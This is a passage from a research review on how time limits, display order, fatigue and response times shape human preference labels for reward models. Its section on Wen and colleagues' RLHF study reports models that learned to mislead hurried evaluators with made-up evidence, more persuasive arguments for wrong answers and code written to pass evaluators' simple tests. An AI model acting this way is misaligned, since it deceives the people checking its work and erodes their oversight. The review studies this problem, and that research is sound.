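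The same experiment compared many quick judgements with a few slow ones, keeping the total viewing time per article at about 150 seconds. Twenty-five Americans with six seconds each scored 0.54 as a group, and three with 50 seconds each scored 0.48. The corresponding scores for Indian workers were 0.38 and 0.49. Neither approach was reliably better, even on a task where skimming works fairly well.

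*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) also found that time limits made people judge relevance faster without significantly changing the quality of their judgments. Assessors did as well, and usually better, when they saw a paragraph-long excerpt instead of the whole document.

That result helps explain why judging quickly does so little harm here. A reader can often tell from one paragraph whether an article is about carbon monoxide poisoning, but not whether everything it says about the subject is true. Maddalena's workers did worst on the two most technical topics, and Maddalena suggests that time limits may suit general topics better. The nearest equivalent in preference labelling is comparing a pair in which one output plainly doesn't answer the question.

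### When the evidence takes longer to find

QuALITY, a reading test published in 2022, has passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and questions meant to be impossible to answer by skimming. Readers under a tight time limit could answer only about half of the questions, while people without one answered more than nine in ten correctly. Because the questions were selected for this purpose, the drop shows how much a time limit can matter, but not how much it matters for an average pair of chatbot outputs.

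*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment. It gave 393 online participants either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay. In an earlier trial without a limit, people had taken 20 minutes on average. Participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, in return for dropping lawsuits against it. Some participants had a chatbot for all or part of the task, and others had none.

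After the essay, participants classified each document by its relevance, its trustworthiness and the side it supported. Averaged over the chatbot conditions, those given 10 minutes got about 35% of these classifications right, and those given 30 minutes got about 43%. The effect of time was statistically significant (F(1,381) = 23.29, p < 0.001), but the F value implies that time accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores not explained by other factors in the analysis.

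Documents that participants said they hadn't read counted as wrong, so part of the improvement may come from reading more documents rather than judging each one better. This distinction matters less for rating work, since a rater who never reaches the second half of an output also misjudges it.

Essay scores fell more sharply. Among people without a chatbot, the average was 5.76 with 30 minutes and 2.75 with 10, on a scale that gave points for valid arguments and for citing and assessing sources. People with 10 minutes also had less time to write, so the scores don't measure judgement alone. Having a chatbot from the start seemed to help people with 10 minutes and hold back those with 30, although with 30 minutes no single difference in essay scores between chatbot conditions was significant. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking varied only slightly between conditions, which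 suggests that people are poor at noticing how much a time limit has affected their thinking.

Zhi and colleagues clearly describe randomly assigning participants to the chatbot conditions, but not to the two time limits. The longer version also paid $8 instead of $4, so it may have attracted somewhat different people.

### No randomised test on preference labels

None of these experiments had people compare language-model outputs. In the 2026 experiment, participants had a chatbot to help them judge documents written by others. The list-choice experiment by Caplin and colleagues, described earlier, varied a time limit, but its options were sums of money.

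No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters to different time limits for choosing between two language-model outputs. So nobody knows how much a five-minute limit, like those some raters reported, changes the labels compared with a fifteen-minute one. The average effect depends on how many comparisons in a real dataset are decided by a detail that takes minutes to check, and that number is also unknown.

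### Training a model to convince people with little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how well people with little time can check a language model's outputs before and after RLHF. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage from QuALITY and wrote an argument for its choice. Human evaluators saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of programming problems. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs.

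The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. The researchers had first hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, then removed those who did badly in training, were careless or cheated. They also paid more for correct judgements, $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task. Carelessness is therefore less likely to explain the errors than in typical rating work.

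For each task, the evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. No evaluator saw the same question twice. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways and the programming model in one. The table shows how three measures changed. The last, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

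| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: people's judgements of answers and arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The study's best-known figures, increases of 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, are the percentage-point rises in the false-positive rate in the first and last rows. In the first row, evaluators also ended up wrong more than half the time.

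Wen and colleagues calculated false-positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. A few gullible evaluators can't explain it either, because the error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three cases. The figures are still somewhat noisy. The same untrained reading model had a false-positive rate of 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other, which used a different subset of questions.

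As a check, the researchers also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that flaws in those rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading answers.

The study is two years old, and its models were small even then, with seven billion parameters each. A stronger model might earn approval more easily by being right, but its remaining mistakes might also be harder to spot. Such mistakes may also be hard to detect automatically. A method that reads a model's internal activity worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the programs in this study.

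### Why the study does not isolate time

Wen and colleagues had evaluators judge a model before and after it was trained, with the same time limit both times. The rise in evaluators' errors therefore measures the effect of the model's training on people who had that much time, not the effect of the limit.

The study's results don't show how much of the 24-point rise in the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers after RLHF depended on the time limit. If evaluators with unlimited time would have accepted 10% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 34% after it, the rise would have been the same without the limit. If those rates would have been 10% and 12%, nearly all of the rise would have depended on the limit.

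Evaluators in the reading task had too little time to read a whole passage. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 4,000 words, and at 240 words a minute an evaluator can read less than a fifth of it in three minutes. The evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. The programmers, who had a ten-minute limit, spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the earlier ones. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, but still made more mistakes on them.

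The study also provides no direct evidence about reward models trained on hurried labels, because none of its training rewards came from people working under a time limit. The first reading reward came from judgements in an earlier project that had told people to do their best without a time limit. The second came from Chatbot Arena, whose voters also have no limit, although Wen and colleagues suggest that such users may spend only about a minute on a vote. The programming reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, not on human labels.

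The largest increase in false positives therefore followed training on untimed judgements. The study supports the broader claim that a model trained on imperfect human approval can become better at getting wrong answers past people who have little time to check them, but it does not prove that time limits during labelling corrupt a model.

The reading results have another possible explanation. Wen and colleagues list the question and answer options as the model's training input, but don't mention the passage. If the model had no access to the passage, it would have had little chance of earning reward by finding the right answer, and would mainly have learned to argue better. However, they also report that some outputs quoted fragments of the passage and that correctness improved when they rewarded it, so the model must have had at least some ability to improve at the task. This explanation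 doesn't apply to the programming result, because the model received the full problem description.

### From haste to features that are quick to check

The study still helps explain how haste could affect a reward model, because it shows parts of how quick checks lead to misleading outputs. A hurried rater can see that an answer has a citation without checking the citation itself. If answers with citations are right more often, choosing them is a sensible shortcut. Training on the resulting labels then teaches the language model to add citations, whether or not the sources exist.

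Approving answers because they sound confident stops working as a shortcut once training makes wrong answers sound as confident as correct ones. In a made-up example, half of all answers are correct, and 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones sound confident. A rater who approves every confident answer, and no others, is right 70% of the time. Training then makes 95% of both kinds sound confident, without making any more of them correct. The rater's approval rate rises from 60% to 95%, the false-positive rate rises from 40% to 95%, and accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. A developer who watched only the approval rate would think the model had improved greatly.

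In a preliminary study for the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas the full APPS collection has about 34 tests per problem. They therefore chose two simple tests as the reward. Evaluators' verdicts correlated more closely with whether a program passed those two tests (0.59) than with whether it was actually correct (0.49). The correlation with the two tests was almost as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

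After the model was trained on that reward, its wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. One program passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. If the evaluator had drawn four tests at random from the full set, the program would have had less than a 1% chance of passing them all. This case shows how unrepresentative simple tests can be, but Wen and colleagues picked it as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such programs are.

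The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that programmers divide their code into. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on tests, which training had prepared the model to pass. The model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

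In the reading task, the trained model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent. The earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other partway through, which even a hurried reader could notice. Both versions made up evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing.

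Quick checks don't always lead to neat outputs. The programs became less readable because the reward didn't depend on readability. If hurried raters had judged programs by their layout instead of by running tests, training would presumably have improved the layout. To predict what a reward model will overvalue, a developer needs to know which checks the raters make when time is short.

### Length and confident tone

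Much of the evidence on length and tone is older and doesn't directly concern time limits. Wen and colleagues cite several results from 2023, when chatbots were considerably weaker than they are now. They cite *Who Answers It Better?*, in which Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with those on the programming site Stack Overflow, as evidence that people approve flawed answers that are verbose. They cite *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, as evidence of the same problem with assertive answers. These results are better treated as history than as estimates for current models, because a confident tone misleads less when the model is usually right.

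As Wen and colleagues describe it, Singhal and colleagues trained a language model in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) against a reward model based on readers' votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The language model learned to write longer answers of lower quality. This is evidence that a preference for length can pass from human votes through a reward model into a language model's outputs. The experiment doesn't show that haste caused the preference, because readers can take as long as they like before voting.

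Time pressure could even lead raters to favour short answers. A rater with three minutes may resent a 900-word output, or may give up on it and choose a short one that is clearly adequate. When attention is limited, choices depend more on what raters already believe, so those who think long chatbot answers are mostly padding should lean towards short ones. There is no direct evidence on how a time limit changes raters' preference for headings, lists and other formatting.

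### Whether people simply prefer such answers

Chatbots may also produce long and well-formatted outputs because people often want them, not because raters were rushed. In the first section's example of the South African president, the longer answer was also the more accurate one. A list can make instructions easier to follow. If careful raters would choose the same outputs, a reward model that favours length is working as intended, and removing that preference would make the chatbot worse.

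A preference for well-argued answers doesn't easily explain Wen and colleagues' evaluation results, because evaluators had to say whether an output was correct and earned more money when they were right. But the objection does apply to one of the training rewards, which came from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Chatbot Arena asks users which answer is better, and a user may reasonably prefer a well-argued answer to a bare one. The reward model may have learned people's taste accurately and failed because the researchers used it on a task where only correctness mattered, in which case giving users more time to vote wouldn't fix the problem.

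Giving raters more time can help distinguish the two explanations, because it should shrink a preference that comes from haste but leave one that comes from taste about the same. If raters chose the longer of two equally accurate outputs 65% of the time with a three-minute limit and 58% with fifteen minutes, the length advantage in log-odds would fall from 0.62 to 0.32. About half of the original advantage would then be due to the shorter limit, and the rest to taste or to a shortcut that raters take even when they have time to spare.

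## Order, repetition and fatigue in recorded ratings

Nobody has yet randomised time limits for preference labels, but some rating records show how people worked. They may include which output appeared first, whether a rater gave the same answer twice, and how long each judgement took.

### A tilt towards the second output

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) analysed how raters working through Scale AI chose between two chatbot outputs. Three to five people judged most pairs. They could call either output slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid, but they couldn't declare a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair. On these averages, raters preferred the second output in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The remaining pairs averaged to a tie because raters disagreed.

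The 5.1-point difference is small but probably not due to chance. In a sample of about 9,100 tasks, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than two points.

The simplest first-satisfactory rule predicts the opposite, because a rater who takes the first acceptable output favours the one shown first. The earlier formula estimates the share of such judgements as twice the first output's win share minus one. For the pairs with a winner, it gives −6.5%, which is impossible for a share.

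Some raters may still have stopped early, because an overall tilt towards the second output measures only the difference between the habit of choosing the second and the habit of choosing the first. Suppose that, regardless of quality, 10% of judgements go to the first output and 16.5% go to the second, while the other 73.5% split evenly. The second output then wins 53.3% of the time, as it did among the pairs with a winner, even though display order decided more than a quarter of the judgements.

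Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Stronger language models may have written more of the second outputs, in which case the raters were right to prefer them. Or raters may have a recency bias, meaning that the output they read later makes a stronger impression. Similarly, people in the snack experiments described earlier tended to choose the snack they had looked at last.

The raters also scored each output for helpfulness before they chose. The second output scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%, about the same tilt as in their choices. Recency bias could have affected the scores too, because the raters had both outputs in front of them when they scored, so the scores don't settle whether it caused the tilt in choices.

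Slight preferences account for 3.7 points of the second output's 5.1-point lead. Raters judged the second output slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. Among stronger preferences, the second output led by only 23.1% to 21.7%. If stronger models had written more of the second outputs, one would expect the lead to be at least as clear among strong preferences. It seems more likely that raters who saw little difference, and had no tie option, picked the output they had just read. But the helpfulness scores count against this explanation, because raters could give both outputs the same score and the second output's lead in those scores was no smaller.

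### Showing the same pair in reverse

Showing some pairs again with the outputs swapped is a direct test for order effects. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 30 language models across ten Indian languages, repeated 10% of its pairs, or about 1,970, in reverse order. The human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, so display order can't have decided more than about a tenth of the verdicts on these pairs. Neither position had a noticeable advantage overall.

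The conditions favoured consistency. Raters took about five minutes per item, about twice the time needed to read two outputs of the maximum 300 words at 240 words a minute. They also had to explain each choice aloud, and they could declare a tie. Many pairs were probably easy to judge, since the study compared every model with every other, including strong models such as GPT-4o with older ones that did badly in all ten languages.

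Watts and colleagues also took a majority vote of three raters on each pair, which hides individual lapses. If the 90% refers to majority verdicts, as the design suggests, individual raters may have been much less consistent. Suppose there are no ties and each rater independently has the same chance of picking the better output on every pair. Majority verdicts would then repeat 90% of the time even if each rater repeated their own choice only 76% of the time.

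*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found no significant position preference among 29 professional raters of Chinese outputs. These raters averaged about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes each, and could look facts up. The paper shows the result in a chart without a numerical estimate, so an effect as small as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference remains possible. The study doesn't establish that ample time removes position effects, because it didn't vary the time raters had and it differs from HelpSteer2-Preference in language and task design.

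A position bias of a few percentage points does little harm to a reward model if the order of responses is random. Suppose response A is better than response B by 1 in log-odds, and appearing second adds 0.13, roughly the bias in HelpSteer2-Preference. A wins 75.6% of comparisons when it appears second and 70.5% when it appears first, which averages to 73.0%. Without the bias, it would win 73.1%. But if a developer always shows one model's outputs second, the fitted gap between the models includes the whole 0.13 as if it were a difference in quality.

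Language models that act as judges can have larger position effects than human raters. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second output in 61.2% of randomly ordered pairs. GPT-5.1 (53.1%) and Gemini 3 Flash Preview (52.1%) had position effects no larger than those of the human raters in HelpSteer2-Preference.

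### The same rater three days later

Asking raters to judge a pair again also reveals inconsistency unrelated to display order. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether people like chatbots to use personal information about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A language model wrote both answers, one with access to facts about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

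They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 pairs (68%). The last column of the table gives the highest possible average chance that a single label matches the answer the rater would usually choose, if the two judgements are independent and there are no ties. For example, a rater who picks their usual choice 80% of the time will choose the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

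| Strength of first preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate | Highest match with usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

This inconsistency limits how well any reward model can predict individual labels. If the 80% is right, even a model that correctly predicted every rater's usual preference would appear to be wrong on one label in five. The researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs, because raters were so inconsistent when repeating slight preferences, and it predicted 72.8% of the choices. That accuracy looks respectable if the highest achievable score is 85% rather than 100%.

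The sample is too small for precise conclusions. A 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 79%, and would be wider if it accounted for all the judgements coming from only ten people. The 15-point difference between slight and strong preferences could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17).

Participants may change an answer for reasons other than carelessness. They had an "about the same" option, so someone who moved from a slight preference to a tie would count as inconsistent without having reversed their choice. How much personal detail someone wants in an answer may also depend on their mood. On the other hand, the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, which should have made the choices easier to repeat, and some participants may have remembered their first answers.

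*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) compared three ways of recording preferences. Raters who chose one of two outputs repeated their earlier choice 73% of the time after a week. Only five people used that format, so this adds little precision, but 68% and 73% are both close to the 76% calculated above for individuals in PARIKSHA. The gap between "over 90%" and 68% may come largely from majority voting.

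Repeating a pair in the same order can't detect a position habit, because a rater who always clicks on the right-hand output will choose the same output both times. If the outputs swap places, that rater will choose the other one. A project that repeats some pairs in the same order and others with the outputs swapped can estimate position habits separately from other inconsistency.

### Why raters speed up

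A rater's times can fall over a session because of fatigue, practice, boredom or easier later pairs. The drift-diffusion model helps to compare these causes. In the table, a rater starts with a decision boundary a of 2 and an evidence rate v of 0.5, and then one or both change. The sizes of the changes are made up.

| Change later in the session | a | v | Better output chosen | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
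| None | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 3.05 |
| Practice | 2 | 0.75 | 95% | 2.41 |
| Easier pairs | 2 | 0.75 | 95% | 2.41 |
| Boredom | 1.5 | 0.5 | 82% | 1.91 |
| Tiredness, same caution | 2 | 0.375 | 82% | 3.39 |
| Tiredness, less caution | 1.5 | 0.4 | 77% | 2.01 |

Four of the five changes make the rater faster. Two of those improve the labels and two make them worse, so faster rating does not by itself show whether label quality has risen or fallen. Tiredness can slow down a rater who still needs the same amount of evidence to decide. Practice and easier pairs have the same effects on accuracy and time, because both raise the rate at which the rater gathers useful evidence.

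Showing each rater the pairs in a different random order separates the effect of practice from the effect of easier pairs appearing later. The late pairs are then on average as hard as the early ones, so any remaining change comes from the rater. Each rater's late ratings should be compared with their own early ratings, because the people still working in the fourth hour may differ from those who left after the first.

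Developers can use repeated items to separate the effects of practice from those of boredom and tiredness. They can give the same pairs to some raters early and to others late, and compare how often each group picks the better output. This requires pairs with a known answer, or at least a careful reference judgement. Showing a pair twice to the same rater keeps differences between raters from affecting the comparison, but the rater may remember their first answer.

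Randomised breaks can also help separate tiredness from practice, because a rest should relieve tiredness but leave most of the benefit of practice. The breaks have to be random because raters who choose their own tend to stop when they are tired, which makes the period before a break look unusually bad. A rest may also relieve boredom. To tell boredom from tiredness, an experimenter could give some raters a different kind of task of equal difficulty instead of a rest, which should help only those who are bored.

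### Studies of speed and order within a session

None of the studies below used all of these methods, and only the last one concerns preferences.

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and put errors in some of them. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the last seven.

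This 32% drop could come from practice or from the tables themselves, because everyone saw the same three tables first and those may have taken longer to check. Tiredness is a less likely cause because all ten tables took only about nine minutes. The other seven tables appeared in random order, so comparing the fourth table people saw with the tenth would give a better estimate of the effect of practice.

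Error detection can vary greatly between items. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for emissions data. More time would not necessarily have helped people who didn't understand the rules.

In the study, the total time people spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy (below 0.04). But in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, people who spent longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures.

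Beck and colleagues also tested whether early items influence later judgements. The first three AI figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven.

Earlier research by some of the same people did find such effects. Beck and colleagues cite Kern and others (2023) and Beck and others (2024) as evidence that presentation order and screen layout affect how people annotate. Those tasks didn't involve choosing between two outputs, but a similar effect on such choices is plausible. After a run of poor outputs, a rater might lower their standards, so that a mediocre first output seems good enough. A developer could check for this by comparing judgements of the same pair made after good pairs and after bad ones.

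*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) examines image labelling over longer shifts. Workers spent about one second on each question, such as whether the object in a picture was a human being. A "minority report" is an answer that differs from the majority vote, or a "can't solve". The average rate of minority reports was 4.2% in the larger dataset (94 workers, just over a million answers) and 5.2% in the smaller one (18 workers, about 176,000 answers).

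The rates varied from hour to hour and between workers. Liao and colleagues estimated the role of time with a model that accounted for worker, image, question type and day. In the larger dataset, the risk of a minority report fell and then rose as a worker stayed continuously active. The table applies their estimates to an answer with a 4.2% risk at the start.

| Hours of continuous work | Risk of a minority report |
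|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 7.6% |

The later rise looks like fatigue, which Liao and colleagues list among the main drivers of minority reports. The early fall may come from practice. But the exact shape depends partly on their method, which modelled the effect of time with a linear and a squared term and so could only produce a single dip or a single hump. The estimate for the fourth hour depends heavily on that choice. The workers also chose their own hours, so the results don't show the effect of requiring everyone to work for four hours. In the smaller dataset, continuous activity had no significant effect once the model allowed for differences between workers and images.

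The risk of a minority report varied more between workers than over a shift. If a typical worker had a 4.2% risk on a given question, a worker one standard deviation more prone to minority reports would have a risk of about 12.7%, and one a standard deviation less prone would have a risk of about 1.3%. A company that wanted fewer minority reports would therefore gain more from looking at differences between workers than at time on shift.

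However, an answer that differs from the majority isn't always a mistake. In the smaller dataset, 4.6% of all answers were "can't solve", so these made up most of the 5.2%. A worker who honestly reports that a picture is too blurred counts against the average just as one who guesses wrongly does. Disagreement with the majority is even weaker evidence of error in preference labelling, where tastes differ.

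There is less evidence on preferences. Du tracked 15 professional raters in three groups of five. The first group chose the better output, the second used a five-point scale, and the third used sliders to record support for and opposition to each output. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour in the first group, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third.

These figures are consistent with fatigue, and with the idea that forcing people to decide is tiring, but they are weak evidence for either. Each group had five people, so one or two unusually steady raters could account for the difference between formats. Du does not define the measure of quality, so it is hard to say whether 0.08 is a lot. Du also proposed the slider format, which somewhat surprisingly was the fastest too, at 38 seconds per example compared with 45 for a simple choice.

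In the study described earlier, Malaviya and colleagues found no sign that question writers took more shortcuts as they wrote more questions. Fatigue may therefore depend on session length and the kind of work. How much it changes preference labels over a full shift is still unknown.

### What a fast rater proves

Differences in speed between raters are also hard to interpret, for example if several raters compare the same pairs of stories and the slowest typically takes four times as long as the fastest.

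Rating time alone does not prove whether a rater was careful. Some people read quickly, and an experienced reader may need only a few paragraphs to see that one story is better written. A long recorded time may include a phone call.

To check whether the fastest rater was careful, a developer could measure how often that rater agreed with the others on pairs where the others agreed among themselves. This would be better evidence than removing the rater's labels to see how far the overall win rate moves, because even a rater who guesses may change it only slightly. Suppose one system wins 60% of all comparisons, and a rater who supplied a tenth of the labels guessed every time, choosing that system in 50% of cases. Removing that rater's labels would raise the win rate to only 61.1%.

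## Using response time to recover the strength of a preference

A rater's speed is weak evidence of how careful they were, but it may still help measure how strongly they prefer one output to another. In the drift-diffusion model, a larger reward gap means a higher evidence rate (v), so the rater reaches the decision boundary (a) sooner.

Response times are most useful when nearly every choice is the same. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. The choices don't show which products a customer dislikes most, but a quick skip probably means stronger dislike than a slow one.

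Response time alone is an ambiguous measure of preference strength, because a hurried rater answers quickly even when the outputs are equally good. An analyst therefore has to combine response times with choices.

### Dividing the average choice by the average time

Suppose raters judge the same pair many times, and the analyst records +1 when a rater chooses A and −1 when a rater chooses B. When a rater stops, the total evidence is either +a or −a, so its average is a times the mean choice. The random part of the evidence averages out to zero, so the average total must also equal v times the mean time. Setting the two equal gives

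mean choice / mean time = v / a.

The table applies this to a pair with v = 0.5.

| Boundary a | Mean choice | Mean time | Ratio (v/a) | Log-odds (2av) | Ratio × log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 3.05 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |

The hurried rater's preference seems stronger by the ratio but weaker by the log-odds. Multiplying the two measures gives 2v², which doesn't depend on the boundary a. The product is 0.5 for both raters, so v² is 0.25 and the true rate v has a magnitude of 0.5. The majority choice shows which output is preferred. Dividing the log-odds by the ratio gives 2a², which measures how cautious each rater was and is 8 for the careful rater and 2 for the hurried one.

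This multiplication is a worked example, not an established method. It needs many labels for each pair, because log-odds can't be estimated from a single choice, and it assumes that the raters share one boundary. The error can be small even when their boundaries differ. If half the raters use a boundary of 2 and half use 1, the calculation gives a rate of 0.47 instead of 0.5.

A more serious limitation is that v measures only the evidence a rater gathers, which may not reflect the full reward gap. In the first section's example of two programs, a rater who stops reading before reaching the fault produces the same choices and response times as if the programs were equally good. Response time can therefore correct for raters who stop weighing the evidence too soon, but not for evidence they never saw.

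### From ratios to a reward model

Li and colleagues assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's known features, such as the ratings of the foods it contains. For each pair the person has judged several times, they calculate the ratio, then use ordinary least squares to find the feature weights that best predict these ratios. This gives the weights divided by the boundary, a, which is enough to rank the options if one person made all the choices with the same boundary. They also assume a known, constant delay while the person takes in the options.

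They apply it to a "bandit" problem, in which a program chooses which pairs to ask about and must name the best option when its time runs out. The program divides the available time into phases and, after each phase, drops the options with the lowest estimated utility.

Preference datasets for language models usually contain few judgements of each pair, and a reward model is more complicated than a weighted sum. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore train a second model to predict the mean response time t for each pair. With the boundary set to 1, the obvious next step is to choose the reward difference r that minimises the average of (choice − r × t)². But any mistake in t then passes straight into r. They instead minimise the average of

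(choice − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²,

where T is the recorded time and r₀ is a preliminary estimate of the reward difference, for example from a Bradley-Terry fit to the choices.

Suppose the true difference is 1 and the predicted times are 10% too long. The obvious method then gives 0.91. If the preliminary estimate is also 10% too low, the corrected method still gives 0.99, because the two errors multiply to about 1%. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

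Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, response times also reduce the number of labels needed to measure large differences in reward. The next table is calculated from their variance formulas for one pair that raters judge many times. It shows how many labels that pair needs to match the precision of one label for a pair of equally good outputs.

| Reward difference | Better output wins | Labels needed, choices only | Labels needed, choices and times |
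|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 88% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 98% | 14 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 101 | 3.0 |

The number grows exponentially with the reward difference when the developer uses choices alone, but only about linearly when the developer adds response times. The newer error bound is also stronger than the bandit method's because it averages over pairs. The bandit method's bound depends on the pair with the shortest expected decision time, so one very easy pair can weaken it for the whole dataset.

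These savings are largest where raters agree almost unanimously. At a win rate of 73%, using response times reduces the number of labels needed by only about 15%. Rushing raters tends to push win rates towards one half, so a dataset collected under time pressure would have fewer of the pairs that benefit most. The method also assumes that all raters have the same reward function, apart from differences that the recorded features capture.

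### Comparing times within one rater's labels

Raters differ in reading speed and caution, so 40 seconds may be fast for one person and slow for another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups comparisons, for example by rater, and ranks them from fastest to slowest only within each group. It assumes only that a faster choice within a group usually reflects a stronger preference, and it needs no drift-diffusion model.

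The reward model gives each comparison a gap s, which is the score of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one. A dummy item with a gap of zero goes at the bottom of every ranking. The model then builds the ranking from the top, where the chance that a particular comparison comes next is

e^s / (sum of e^s over all the items not yet ranked, including the dummy).

Suppose the reward model gives the two comparisons in a group gaps of 2 and 1. The observed ranking has a probability of 49% if the faster choice has the gap of 2, and 22% if the slower one does. Training raises the probability of the observed ranking, so it pushes the reward model towards larger gaps for faster choices. The dummy item also pushes the model to score the chosen output above the rejected one.

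If a group has only one comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, so developers can mix labels with and without response times. Doubling all of a rater's times has no effect because only their order matters. This also means developers can't use the ranking to detect a rater who hurried through every comparison.

### Raters who want different things

The ratio can favour the wrong output when raters disagree. If raters share a boundary a, the ratio equals the average of their evidence rates, weighted by the time each took, divided by a. Raters with mild preferences take longer, so they count for more. In an earlier example, three in four raters mildly prefer A (v = 0.25) and the rest strongly prefer B (v = −1.25). The average rate is −0.125, which favours B, but with a = 2 the ratio is +0.03, which favours A.

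Echenique and colleagues solve this by weighting each choice according to its response time and averaging the results. They derived the only smooth weight that gives the right average for every v. Simply dividing each choice by its response time would let very fast answers distort the average. With a boundary of 1, this would overstate v by 83% for nearly equal outputs and by 47% at v = 2.

| Response time | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
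|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

Each weighted choice is very noisy, but on average it equals the rater's own v. With enough labels, the average in the example approaches −0.125, even if every rater is anonymous and judges only once. Echenique and colleagues handle many outputs by again assuming that utility is a weighted sum of features and using least squares.

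The right weight depends on the boundary, which they assume is the same for everyone but unknown. They estimate it from the fastest answers, which become rarer as the boundary rises. If L(λ) is the average of e^(−λ × time) over all answers, the estimate is

(ln L(λ) − ln L(4λ)) / √(2λ).

With a large λ, slow answers contribute almost nothing to L. The estimate approaches the true boundary as the number of labels and λ both grow at suitable rates.

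Echenique and colleagues cite a worst-case bound from Gölz and others on methods that use only choices, which holds however many choices are collected. It implies that the best option can have about twice the average utility of the option such a method picks when the boundary is 2, and about 1.3 times when the boundary is 1.

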